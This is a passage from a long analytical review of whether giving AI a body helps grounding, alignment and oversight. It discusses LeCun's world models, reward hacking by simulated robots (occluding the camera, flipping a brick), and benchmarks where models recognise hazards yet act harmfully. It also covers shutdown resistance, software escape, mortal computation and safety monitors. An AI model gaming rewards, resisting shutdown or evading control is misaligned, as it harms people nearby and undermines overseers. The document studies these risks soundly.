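Paolo and colleagues also argue that language models can't properly care about truth, and that an agent learns how facts should guide its actions only by living in the world and interacting with it. Their main experimental evidence is a study of kittens.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark. Their only time in the light was three hours a day, over eight weeks, in a carousel that held two kittens. One kitten could walk, and a mechanism used its movements to carry the other around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed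 no sign of doing so.

Other researchers had trouble replicating this. One team suspected that the passengers had paid less attention. They showed toy cars racing round a track to some kittens that couldn't walk, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. These kittens could tell the drop from the shallow side. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so the result doesn't show that a completely passive animal would learn. They also report another interpretation of the original study, in which both kittens saw the same things but the passenger had not yet learned to connect what it saw to its legs.

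On all these interpretations, the successful kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. A robot carrying a tray of glasses needs that skill too, but none of the kittens had to follow an instruction or work out what someone else wanted. The learning may also be narrow. In an experiment by Held's team, people wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. The participants learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when they steered themselves in a wheelchair. If machines are similar, a robot that has spent months wiping tables may have learned little about carrying the things on them.

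Paolo and colleagues also argue that embodied agents would be easier to align with human values. Developers of language models have to collect and edit huge amounts of text, whereas developers of an embodied agent can define its goals. Paolo and colleagues consider this more straightforward and compare it to raising children or training pets. They accept that such agents would still need oversight.

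One of their own examples suggests that this is too optimistic. They consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models, because these systems learn by interacting with users, but they acknowledge that the systems can encourage addiction and spread harmful content. The objective of holding people's attention was easy to define, but most users wouldn't have chosen it. Editing data takes more work than writing down a goal, but the hard part of setting a goal is finding one that matches what people want.

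### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reject premise 2. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, which the household robot can illustrate:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with the word "jigsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The robot's word is about jigsaws |
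| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own sensory and motor representations | The word is linked to how a jigsaw looks and how to lift a piece |
| Relational | A word and other words | A jigsaw is a kind of puzzle |
| Communicative | What a speaker means and what the listener understands | Owner and robot agree that "clear the table" doesn't include the jigsaw |
| Epistemic | A word and stored information | The robot looks up "jigsaw" in a database |

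They think Harnad's problem is about referential grounding, and that his sensory solution doesn't provide it. Linking the word "horse" to a sensory image only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the image represent a horse.

According to the theories of meaning that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, a representation refers to a thing if it has a causal connection to that thing and a history of learning that sets a standard for representing it correctly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who have handled it. Text extends that chain to language models, which gives them the causal connection. Next-word prediction provides the wrong standard, since it only rewards matching a text. But when developers also reward a model for true answers,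 the model can be wrong about uranium itself, so on these theories its word "uranium" refers to uranium.

A body doesn't guarantee reference either. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that the robot can perform. Nobody trained the language model on whether the apple arrived, so attaching it to a robot didn't change what its words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent in a simulated room that learned an unfamiliar object was called a "dax" and then earned rewards for picking up the right object. They have little doubt that the agent's word "dax" refers to the object.

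This is a good argument against the claim that only embodied systems can refer to things, although it depends on a contested theory of meaning. It gives less reason to expect a language model's answers to be accurate. People who rate the answers reward what looks true to them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can refer to something while often being wrong about it. They also don't claim that language models understand anything.

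The owner mostly needs the robot to have communicative grounding. A robot could refer to tables and jigsaws and still not know that this family wants the jigsaw left out until Sunday. It can find that out by asking, which depends much more on a shared language than on a body.

### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

LeCun agrees that text is not enough, partly because there is so little of it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, which are systems meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

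*World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026), compares the data available to a language model and to a child. A typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that much text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each of the child's 2 million optic nerve fibres carries about 1 byte per second. The child has therefore taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or a little over 1.1 × 10¹⁴, which is more than the model.

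The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned. A child staring at a wall receives 2 million bytes every second and learns almost nothing from most of them, while a few hundred bytes of text can explain why metal shouldn't go in a microwave. The amount of sensory data can't be the whole explanation either. V-JEPA 2, a model LeCun also describes in his lecture, learned from a million hours of video, about sixty times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet he said in the same lecture that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without practice, and that robots come nowhere close.

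LeCun says the design of the model also matters. A system that generates video has to predict every detail, including unpredictable ones. His models turn each observation into an abstract summary and predict only the next summary. Planning also uses these summaries. In one robot system he describes, the planner looks for actions that bring its predicted summary as close as possible to the summary of a target state.

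This suggests stating a goal without words, by showing the robot a picture of a cleared table. The picture can show whether the jigsaw should stay. But it leaves out whatever is outside the frame and everything that happens along the way, so a plan that tips the plates onto the floor behind the camera could match it perfectly. The summary might also omit something the owner cares about, such as a crack in a glass, because training favours predictable details and has no information about which details are valuable.

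LeCun's systems also learn mainly by watching. V-JEPA 2 learned from recorded, unlabelled video, so it is more like the kitten that was carried than the one that walked, but its developers have made a version that predicts the results of a robot's actions. If this approach succeeds, it will support the view that sensory data matter and weaken Paolo and colleagues' stronger claim that understanding comes only from interacting with the world.

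### Knowing what "clean" means and being moved to clean

Understanding what "clean" means gives a robot no reason to clean things rather than dirty them. Even if the argument for grounding is entirely right, and a robot that has handled thousands of plates has a better concept of "clean" than any language model, the robot could use that concept to sort the plates or to find the cleanest tablecloth and spill wine on it.

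Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as a difference in "direction of fit". A factual statement is correct if it fits the world, while a goal is satisfied when the world has changed to fit it. Learning to recognise clean plates gives a robot an accurate way to judge whether the statement "this plate is clean" is true, but no tendency to make it true.

LeCun's designs also keep the world model separate from the goals. In his diagrams, the world model only predicts the result of each action, and the task objective and guardrails are outside it. LeCun (2024) had already listed learning from sensory input as a separate requirement from being controllable and safe, which he wanted to achieve "By design, not by fine-tuning".

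Paolo and colleagues could reply that an agent that acts in the world learns what is good or bad as well as facts. A robot that touches a hot pan and damages its gripper learns that hot pans are bad. But it can learn this only if it already has a drive to avoid damage, either a reward term or a stake in its own existence. Even then, it learns only what is bad for itself, so it has a reason to avoid hot pans but no reason yet to keep them away from a baby.

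They want embodied agents to value their ties to people as well as their own survival. That would help, but the agent's concern for people would have to come from whatever made it value those ties. Grounding would only help the agent recognise people and notice when they were in danger.

### What "clear the table" leaves out

Critics of the argument for grounding can even argue that a body makes goals harder to state. A chatbot that misunderstands "clear the table" writes an unhelpful paragraph, while a robot given the same instruction has to choose a position, speed and force for its arm at every moment, none of which are in the instruction.

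Force is the simplest case. To lift an object between two fingers, each finger must press with at least W/(2μ), where W is the object's weight and μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. Suppose a wine glass weighs 2 newtons and breaks if a finger presses with more than 20 newtons. The robot needs 2 newtons per finger when the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, but 10 when the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.1. A full casserole dish that weighs 30 newtons needs 30 per finger even when dry, which would crush the glass. No single force limit works for both objects, so the robot has to recognise what it is holding, how heavy it is and whether it is wet.

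How much care an object needs also depends on things a camera can't see. Two mugs may look equally sturdy, but one may matter more to its owner because a grandmother made it. A sheet of paper under a plate could be a takeaway menu that can be thrown away or a signed contract that should be kept.

The robot also has to avoid hurting the people at the table. Suppose its arm and a toddler's hand move towards each other, the arm at 1 metre per second and the hand at 1.5, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react. They could close a gap of (1 + 1.5) × 0.3 = 0.75 metres before the arm begins to brake. Slowing the arm to 0.2 metres per second reduces this only to about half a metre, because the child is still moving. A robot that keeps that distance from everyone can hardly clear a small table while the family is sitting at it. To work any closer, it has to tell an adult reaching for a cup from a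 toddler reaching for a knife.

Side effects are harder to put into a rule. Designers might penalise the robot for every change it makes to the room apart from removing the dishes, but that would also penalise it for scraping leftovers into the bin and running the tap. If they penalise every change, whatever its cause, the robot has a reason to blow out the candles, because burning candles get shorter. The designers would have to list which changes matter, and write a different list for each household.

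The robot also has to know when it has finished. If every wipe removes half of the remaining crumbs, ten wipes leave about a thousandth of them, and a robot that earns points for each crumb it removes still has a reason to continue. It also has to judge whether people have finished eating, since someone who leaves the table for a moment may be coming back for their dessert. Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a hot pan.

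People rarely spell out any of this to each other, and a ten-year-old can clear a table without being told. A language model can also list most of these points if asked what could go wrong while clearing a table. The critics are right that nobody could write the complete instruction, but someone may still be able to convey it, because a robot that understands ordinary language might fill in the gaps as a person would, as long as it notices the relevant facts in time and acts on them.

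### Reward errors in machines that act

Robots that learn from rewards have had less common sense to draw on, and some of them have found behaviour that scored well without doing the job. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people short video clips and asking which behaviour looked better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

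The robot in this case learned through a body, and its experience of moving the hand allowed it to find the trick. The raters lacked information because they saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene, and more grounding for the robot wouldn't have helped them.

Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind had similar trouble the same year when they trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to raise that face by turning the brick upside down instead of stacking it.

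Errors like these also occur in reward functions for driving, where the consequences would be worse. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues ran eight simple checks on reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check looks at how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 for a crash, and earns nothing while parked. A car that crashes every 200 kilometres then gains 200 points for every 100 it loses, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Each term in this reward is sensible, but their relative sizes are wrong, which is easy to miss without working through an example.

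These cases are old, and all of them involve either simulations or reward functions on paper. They show that learning by acting can expose a bad reward but doesn't protect against one. They reveal little about the robots that companies are building now, many of which rely on language models with a great deal of knowledge about glasses, toddlers and hot pans. Better evidence about those robots comes from testing whether the models recognise danger and act on it.

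### Judging a hazard

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise what people judge to be safe, using questions about images and written scenarios, some of which come from real injury reports. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the score is the share of answers that match human judgements. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the benchmark to test "constitutions", written rules of safe behaviour that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle, and the wording of a constitution now affects the results. When software amended one machine-written constitution, agreement with human judgements rose from 68.7% to 80.6%.

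That still leaves disagreement in about one case in five. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduces a later version, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos, questions about how severe an injury would be, and tasks involving physical constraints. But a correct answer to a question about danger doesn't show what the same model would do when controlling a robot arm.

Several benchmarks put models in charge of simulated households, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises some of the earlier results. SafeAgentBench gave agents 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and the agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. On detailed hazardous tasks, the highest rate of risky behaviour was 69%. In AGENTSAFE, which has 1,350 hazardous tasks, even models that perceived the scene well refused almost none of them.

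Refusing is the wrong response to most household risks, because the job can usually be done safely. IS-Bench tests whether agents can do this in 161 scenarios containing 388 risks, and checks some safety conditions just before each action as well as at the end. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of cleaning a sink that has an electric blender in it, where the safe procedure is to move the blender to the countertop before wiping. An agent that wiped first and moved the blender afterwards would leave the kitchen in the same final state, so a test of the result alone would miss the danger. Telling agents to reason about safety made them safer in IS-Bench, but they completed fewer tasks.

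### Acting on the judgement

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested judging and planning separately. In the judging test, nine language models read 1,000 descriptions of an action and its surroundings, half of them safe, and had to say whether each action was safe. In the planning test, the models had to write complete plans for 243 household tasks in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. In one task, the model has to plan how to heat a slice of potato in a microwave that contains a metal spoon. The objects it could use include a dirty plate, a metal plate and an expired potato.

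Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions in the judging test, but only 78.19% of its plans both completed the task and avoided every hazard. All the other models scored below 65% on plans, although several did well on the judging test. The models received exact written descriptions of every object, so the gap can't be explained by errors in visual perception or by a failure to connect words to things through the senses.

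Part of the gap arises because small failure rates add up over many hazards. A planner that handled each of 12 independent hazards correctly 98% of the time would get past all of them only about 78% of the time (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). Planning also requires the model to look for dangers while working out how to do the task, whereas in the judging test it assesses a single action and is reminded about safety.

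The models in that test were no longer the latest when the results came out. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, by having them control a simulated robot arm. The benchmark contains 91 hazardous scenes, based on types of hazard from housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys, and 12 similar scenes without a hazard. Some instructions are openly harmful, such as placing a knife on a baby. Others are ordinary requests, such as turning on the stove, and only the image shows why the robot shouldn't comply. None of the hazardous tasks can be finished safely, so the robot has to decline. The simulator checks whether the harm happens, and its result matched the majority view of three human annotators in 98 of 100 sampled episodes.

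Twelve of the systems were vision-language models, which take in images and text and moved the arm by choosing from a small set of commands. When Chang and colleagues asked whether carrying out each instruction would be risky, ten of the twelve classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When the same models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of the episodes. They caused the most harm when only the image showed the danger. In scenarios where the robot could put something like medicine within a child's reach, harm occurred in 61.1% of episodes.

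The details suggest several causes, although this looks like a clear case of knowing about a harm without being motivated to avoid it. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. It may not have noticed the danger until someone asked about it, since the question itself is a strong hint. In another case, GPT-6 Astra noticed a cat in the path of a microwave door, planned to avoid it, and hit it anyway because it failed to control the arm or judge the distance. Only the remaining cases, where a model recognises the harm and goes ahead regardless, fit the explanation that it lacks motivation.

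The test conditions probably made the models look somewhat worse than they might be in a real product. The instructions did not mention safety, and the researchers set the models' reasoning to low and rewrote many of the requests to disguise the danger or give it an innocent reason. Telling the models that the home was real probably had the opposite effect. The researchers included that sentence because without it the models often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

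The other eight systems bear more directly on the argument for grounding because they have far more training in physical action than the other twelve. They are vision-language-action models, which developers train on demonstrations of robot movements to turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. They almost never declined a task, and they did little harm only because they usually failed at the tasks. After Chang and colleagues trained three of them further on harmless demonstrations, those three completed more of the safe tasks and also caused more harm.

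That counts against the conclusion that embodied learners will follow instructions more sensibly, though it isn't a fair test of everything Paolo and colleagues propose. The models learned by copying demonstrations rather than from the consequences of their own actions, and nothing in their training showed them how to decline. A robot that had broken a few hundred glasses might behave differently, but it couldn't be allowed to hurt babies in order to learn not to, so it would have to learn that some other way.

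Vision-language models judge hazards well when asked, so a robot could consult one before every movement. The check would have to be fast as well as accurate, and *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests the detection of unsafe actions in 438 household cases, proposes a two-part monitor designed to balance the two. False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. In the CAPSafe judging test, Gemini 3 Pro missed almost none of the unsafe actions but rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. At that rate, if the errors were independent, it would interrupt more than 99% of tasks with 20 safe steps. The safe examples in that test resembled dangerous ones more than most kitchen work does, so the real rate should be lower. But even a 3% rate would interrupt nearly half of 20-step tasks, and the robot's owner would soon be tempted to turn the check off.

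## Whether a physical machine is easier to oversee and stop

Some people think AI would be safer with a body. If a robot misjudges a hazard, its owner can unplug it, whereas a program running on rented servers in another country is harder to stop. In this argument, embodiment means only that the agent is a machine in a particular place. It doesn't matter whether the agent learned through its senses or has to keep itself going.

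### The case for a body

The forum essay *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI* suggests that a body might be a "built-in safety feature". Eyes, ears and skin confine a mind to what is happening around it, which the author thinks keeps its experience on a scale that people can understand. A mind with a body also has to use muscles and overcome inertia to move a cup. Software spread across a network has neither limit, and may have "no single physical point of origin or control". The author asks designers to consider physical constraints worth keeping, but doesn't want every AI confined to a humanoid robot.

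LeCun told Russell in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that even the most intelligent machine is "limited by physics", and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to attack. He added that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent.

The essay is a thought experiment and offers no evidence. Applied to a household robot, its practical claims are that people can see the robot, find it and unplug it. The robot also moves slowly, runs out of battery, has an arm with limited reach and can't make itself a second body.

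A physical machine is easier to oversee and stop in some ways. A child can see that a robot is reaching for the jigsaw, whereas finding the equivalent mistake in a software agent's log may take an expert. A robot's battery also limits how long it can run. A robot that draws 250 watts from a 1-kilowatt-hour battery stops within four hours if nobody lets it recharge.

The claim about comprehensible experience is weaker. A camera in one kitchen limits what a robot sees, but the language model controlling it may have been trained on much of the internet, and watching the arm reveals little about why it moves. LeCun's remark applies to every computer. A data centre is bigger than a robot, stays in one place and uses far more power, so by his reasoning it is easier to stop. People can physically stop any machine, so being able to stop a robot is no particular reason to prefer one.

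The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper, concludes that a body makes AI more dangerous, because an AI system without one usually has to persuade a person to act before it can cause physical harm, and a capable robot wouldn't need to. The essay compares a robot with software that can do anything instantly, while the white paper compares it with software that can't do physical work itself. The white paper's comparison is closer to how developers build robots, because they add a body to a model that may keep its internet connection. With that connection, the model could still try to empty a bank account online instead of using its robot arm. The institute accepts that today's leading AI systems would find it easier to recruit a person than to do difficult physical work through a robot, but it expects that to change soon.

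### What the plug disconnects

Cutting a robot's power stops its body but not a model that runs in a data centre, although the model's developer can halt or correct the model for every robot from one place. Robot makers have strong reasons to put the computing on board instead, as makers of self-driving cars do, because a delay or a dropped connection could be dangerous. Cutting the power then stops both the model and the body, which is what the essay's author would want.

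The developer loses some control in exchange. People who use a model on a company's servers can only send it requests, which the company can monitor and refuse. Someone with the model on a robot at home has the software itself, and the institute expects this to make robots harder to secure against misuse. A permanent network connection would restore some of the developer's control. But Benjamin Alt, Laurie Burns-Mill and Andrew Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to test physical AI, warn that connecting whole fleets of robots this way brings its own security and privacy risks. A household robot carries a camera and microphone around the home and stores the floor plan. An owner who wants the maker to be able to stop the robot in an emergency has to let the maker keep a connection to it.

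People also have to be willing to stop the machine. The institute suggests that we may trust and depend on a machine more readily when it has a body, which could make an owner slow to intervene. In workplaces, the obstacle is more likely to be dependence. Alt and colleagues point out that companies redesign warehouses and ports around what machines do well, while the people who used to do the work lose the skill. Staff could still switch the machines off, but deliveries would stop. A robot may also act to prevent its own shutdown, as the robot dog sometimes did.

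### One model in many bodies

A robot can't copy its body, but its maker can copy the model into every robot it sells. Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots, each working eight hours a day, and their shared model has a fault that causes an accident once every 100,000 hours of work. A single robot would work for about 34 years, on average, before the fault caused an accident. The fleet would work 80,000 hours a day, so it would have about four accidents every five days.

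Those accidents would at least be scattered. If the fault had a common trigger, such as a particular date or an incompatible software update, all 10,000 robots could fail on the same morning. A hospital's spare robot would have the same problem.

Sharing a model also makes repairs easier, because engineers have one fault to correct instead of 10,000. If they send the correction over the network within a day, the fleet has roughly one more accident in the meantime. If technicians have to visit every home and manage 100 a day, the work takes 100 days, and the robots still waiting have about 40 accidents. Alt and colleagues warn that stopping or reconfiguring a fleet may require visits like these, to warehouses and hospitals as well as homes. The company could ask owners to switch their robots off immediately, but some wouldn't see the message and others would ignore it.

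Even the limit on copying bodies may not last. Alt and colleagues raise the possibility of robots that build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. Such robots would need factories, parts and energy, so people who controlled these could still prevent the copying. That is a much better safeguard than any against copying a file.

### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton has described a type of computing, which he calls mortal computation, that would make the model as hard to copy as the body. Digital chips of the same design give the same answer to the same calculation, so a trained model works equally well on any of them. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages, and no two pieces behave exactly alike. *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, outlines how a learning algorithm could exploit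 the quirks of one piece of hardware without having a good model of them. Whatever the computer learned would then work only on that piece and would be lost when it broke.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) defines mortal computation as computation that is inseparable from the physical material carrying it out. Organisms also compute this way, and their knowledge is lost when they can no longer maintain themselves. The paper argues that research on artificial general intelligence may need to take mortal computation seriously, and perhaps even abandon computation that can be copied from one machine to another.

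A mortal agent is attractive for oversight because it would exist in only one place. It couldn't escape by sending its software to another computer, and a thief who copied its files would gain little. A bad habit that one robot learned would stay with that robot. Destroying the hardware would destroy everything the agent had learned, so unplugging the machine would shut down the whole agent, as the essay's author imagines.

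The main drawback of analog computers is slow learning. An old analog computer can pass on what it knows only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Identical digital models can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. According to the University of Toronto's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also thinks people would be unlikely to stop a digital superintelligence that tried to take control. This creates a conflict for companies, because the ability to run as identical copies makes digital models both worth building and hard to contain.

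Mortal computation would make some kinds of oversight harder too. Engineers couldn't restore last week's version of a robot after it learned something dangerous, or test a copy before letting the original into a kitchen. Inspectors of a fleet of 10,000 robots would have to examine 10,000 different agents. The robots might also have more reason to resist damage. In the coffee example, a copyable robot has little incentive to protect itself if an identical one can fetch the coffee, but a mortal robot might be the only one that knows how to fetch it.

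The protection could also be incomplete. Someone could feed an analog machine millions of test inputs, record the outputs and train a digital model to imitate them. Hinton calls this method of transfer slow, but a computer could send inputs much faster than a child can ask questions. The machine's mortality would then depend on how much time and access copying required. The models in current robots are ordinary digital software, so they offer none of this protection.

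### Half a metre before anyone reacts

The essay relies on a body to slow an agent down. A robot arm is slow compared with software, but it is fast compared with a person's reactions. If a supervisor takes 0.5 to 1 second to notice a problem and press the stop button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 0.5 to 1 metre in that time. Braking adds v²/(2a), where v is the arm's speed and a is its deceleration, which comes to 0.1 metres at a deceleration of 5 m/s². The arm therefore travels 0.6 to 1.1 metres before it stops, which could take it across a small dining table.

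The supervisor could insist on a slower robot. The arm would have to move at about 13 centimetres per second to stop within 10 centimetres, given a reaction time of three-quarters of a second, and each movement would take nearly eight times as long. A sensor that detects the problem and starts braking within 0.05 seconds would instead stop the arm within 15 centimetres at full speed. For problems within arm's reach, an automatic stop is much more useful than an attentive supervisor, provided that the sensor can recognise the problem.

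These figures apply only when someone is already watching. A supervisor who checks ten robots in turn, for three seconds each, leaves each robot unobserved for 27 seconds at a time. People can still catch problems over longer periods, such as a robot that has started putting the wrong things in the bin, but they are an unreliable last safeguard against sudden movements.

### Harm that nobody can undo

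If a software agent deletes the wrong files, its operator can often restore them from a backup. Alt and colleagues consider direct contact with the physical world the most dangerous property of robots, because the consequences are often irreversible. Software can also cause irreversible harm, such as leaking a medical record, so the difference is one of degree. But returning a robot to an earlier version of its model only prevents the next accident and doesn't repair the damage already done. For this reason, *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other physical AI, lists the ability to recover from a fault as a safety property separate from the ability to withstand one.

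Developers of software agents can also test them in a sandbox, where mistakes don't matter. The equivalent for robots is a simulator, which only approximates the real world. Feng and colleagues note that simulators commonly assume accurately calibrated sensors, fixed delays, simple contact between objects and a world that resets after every attempt. A real robot that drops a glass has to deal with the broken pieces, while a simulated one finds a new glass on the table at its next attempt. A test that counts this reset as a recovery will overstate how safe the robot is.

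Testing in real homes would avoid these errors, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't ethically or legally run experiments in which robots may hurt people. Waiting for accidents to happen naturally takes a long time. To be 95% confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours, engineers need about 3 million hours without any, because the chance of seeing none at that rate is e⁻³, or about 5%. A hundred robots running day and night would need more than three years. By then their maker would probably have updated the model several times, and it isn't clear how much of the evidence would apply to the new version.

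If people can't undo an action, they have to judge it beforehand. Feng and colleagues recommend human approval for actions that are irreversible, forceful, socially risky or sensitive for privacy. A robot can wait for approval before throwing away papers, but it can't wait when it has to catch a falling pan. The robot must also recognise which actions need approval. If it mistakes a signed contract for waste paper, it won't ask before throwing it away.

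### Money and research on physical AI safety

Companies that build AI models for robots have raised more than $18.7 billion, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. About $7.9 billion went to firms that focus on the models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoid robots. The institute estimates that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero", and knows of no other area of frontier AI where safety funding is so small relative to total funding.

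The institute is a new nonprofit seeking donations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its comparison exaggerates the gap. The total includes $1.23 billion raised by World Labs, for which robotics is only one of several uses. The estimate also leaves out safety work that companies pay for during ordinary development, and the institute acknowledges decades of research on keeping industrial robots from hitting people. Any reasonable correction would still leave a large gap, because that older research mostly concerns machines that do one narrow task.

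Published success rates for the new models are typically 80–90% in controlled tests. The institute worries less about the remaining 10–20% than about later robots that do well in tests and then cause harm in situations nobody tested. It reasons that customers won't buy a robot that fails so often. This is plausible, but it assumes that buyers will notice failures and refuse to accept them. Alt and colleagues reply that employers have previously introduced machines that injured many workers, and that regulators restricted them only afterwards.

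Research on defences is also uneven. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers: its physical parts, system software, decision-making and cloud services. They rate how thoroughly 24 earlier surveys cover each layer, though these ratings do not measure how well the defences work. They write that no earlier survey deals rigorously with all four layers, but in their own table they give full marks on all four to a Chinese survey from 2025. Either way, most researchers have studied the layers separately, while a fault can pass through several. For example, a badly calibrated sensor can put an obstacle in the wrong place, so that the planner chooses a bad route and the motors follow it correctly.

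Li and colleagues reviewed more than 500 papers and found that safety measures often suit only a particular robot, task or environment. They see no shared way of describing failures that would let makers of household robots learn from failures in warehouses. Feng and colleagues and the Physical AI Safety Institute both say that the safety training language models receive as chatbots doesn't carry over reliably to robots.

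### Safeguards outside the learned model

Engineers can limit the damage a robot does without improving its model. Feng and colleagues recommend that a language model only propose plans and never control the motors directly, and that separate programs check each plan before the robot moves.

An established design called Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which may contain a learned model, with a simple backup. The advanced controller normally runs the robot. A monitor checks whether the robot is about to leave the set of states that engineers have shown to be safe. If so, it switches control to the backup, which might slow a robot arm and hold it still. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are small programs, and not the learned model.

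A less drastic safeguard changes a command by as little as possible. Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person, and d is the current distance between them. A filter can limit the arm's speed towards the person to k(d − 0.2), where k is a number the engineers choose. With k equal to 1 per second, the limit is 0.8 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, 0.3 at half a metre and zero at 0.2. If the model's command is 0.5 metres per second, the filter allows it at 1 metre and reduces it to 0.3 at half a metre. This is a simple example of a control barrier function. It guarantees the gap only if the person stands still and the sensors measure d correctly, so a real filter needs extra distance to allow for movement and sensor errors.

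These programs avoid part of the difficulty with Byrnes's Judge. A simple program can measure distance, speed and force, even though it can't recognise a flourishing Mars colony. But its simplicity also limits what it can prevent. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. It could do so without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

Force limits need care even for direct contact. IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, says force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as a padded arm, while pressure limits matter for sharp edges. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same push exerts 10,000 newtons per square centimetre through a blade touching 0.01 square centimetres. A safe arm can therefore become dangerous when it picks up a knife, so the safety controller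 has to account for what the arm is holding.

Stopping a machine can also be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a hot pan. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a walking robot that stops may topple onto someone. The backup controller therefore needs a safe action for each situation, which is harder to design than an off switch.

Li and colleagues also recommend mechanical protection, such as brakes, physical force limits and flexible parts, because it works independently of the AI. A robot with a weak motor can't crush a hand, whatever commands its model sends, but it also can't lift a full casserole dish, so this protection makes the robot somewhat less useful. Alt and colleagues add that a robot might alter its own hardware, including the parts meant to restrain it. A robot with good hands and a screwdriver might get at a sealed brake, which a software agent can't do. Designers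 should therefore put such parts where the robot's arms can't reach them.

### What the robot standards require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including its tools and task. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with only a few in 2011. Part 1 also includes new cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*.

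In Part 2, ISO (2025) sets requirements for three kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A protective stop triggers automatically, for example when someone steps through a light beam. A normal stop is for routine use, such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that a normal stop must not release the load by accident. It should also discourage staff from using the emergency button as an ordinary off switch. Other sections cover power failures and how to prevent a stopped robot from restarting unexpectedly.

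When people and robots share a space, Part 2 offers two main approaches. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone, as in the calculation for the arm. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it can be. The annex on calculating the separation distance is binding, while the annex on contact limits is only guidance. The same arm might be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade, so ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only a whole application can be safe for people to work beside.

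These functions need to be very reliable. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, a function at the second-lowest of four levels must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation, on average. Nobody can yet show similar reliability for a learned model that fails at one task in ten, which is the best reason for keeping the stop function separate from the model.

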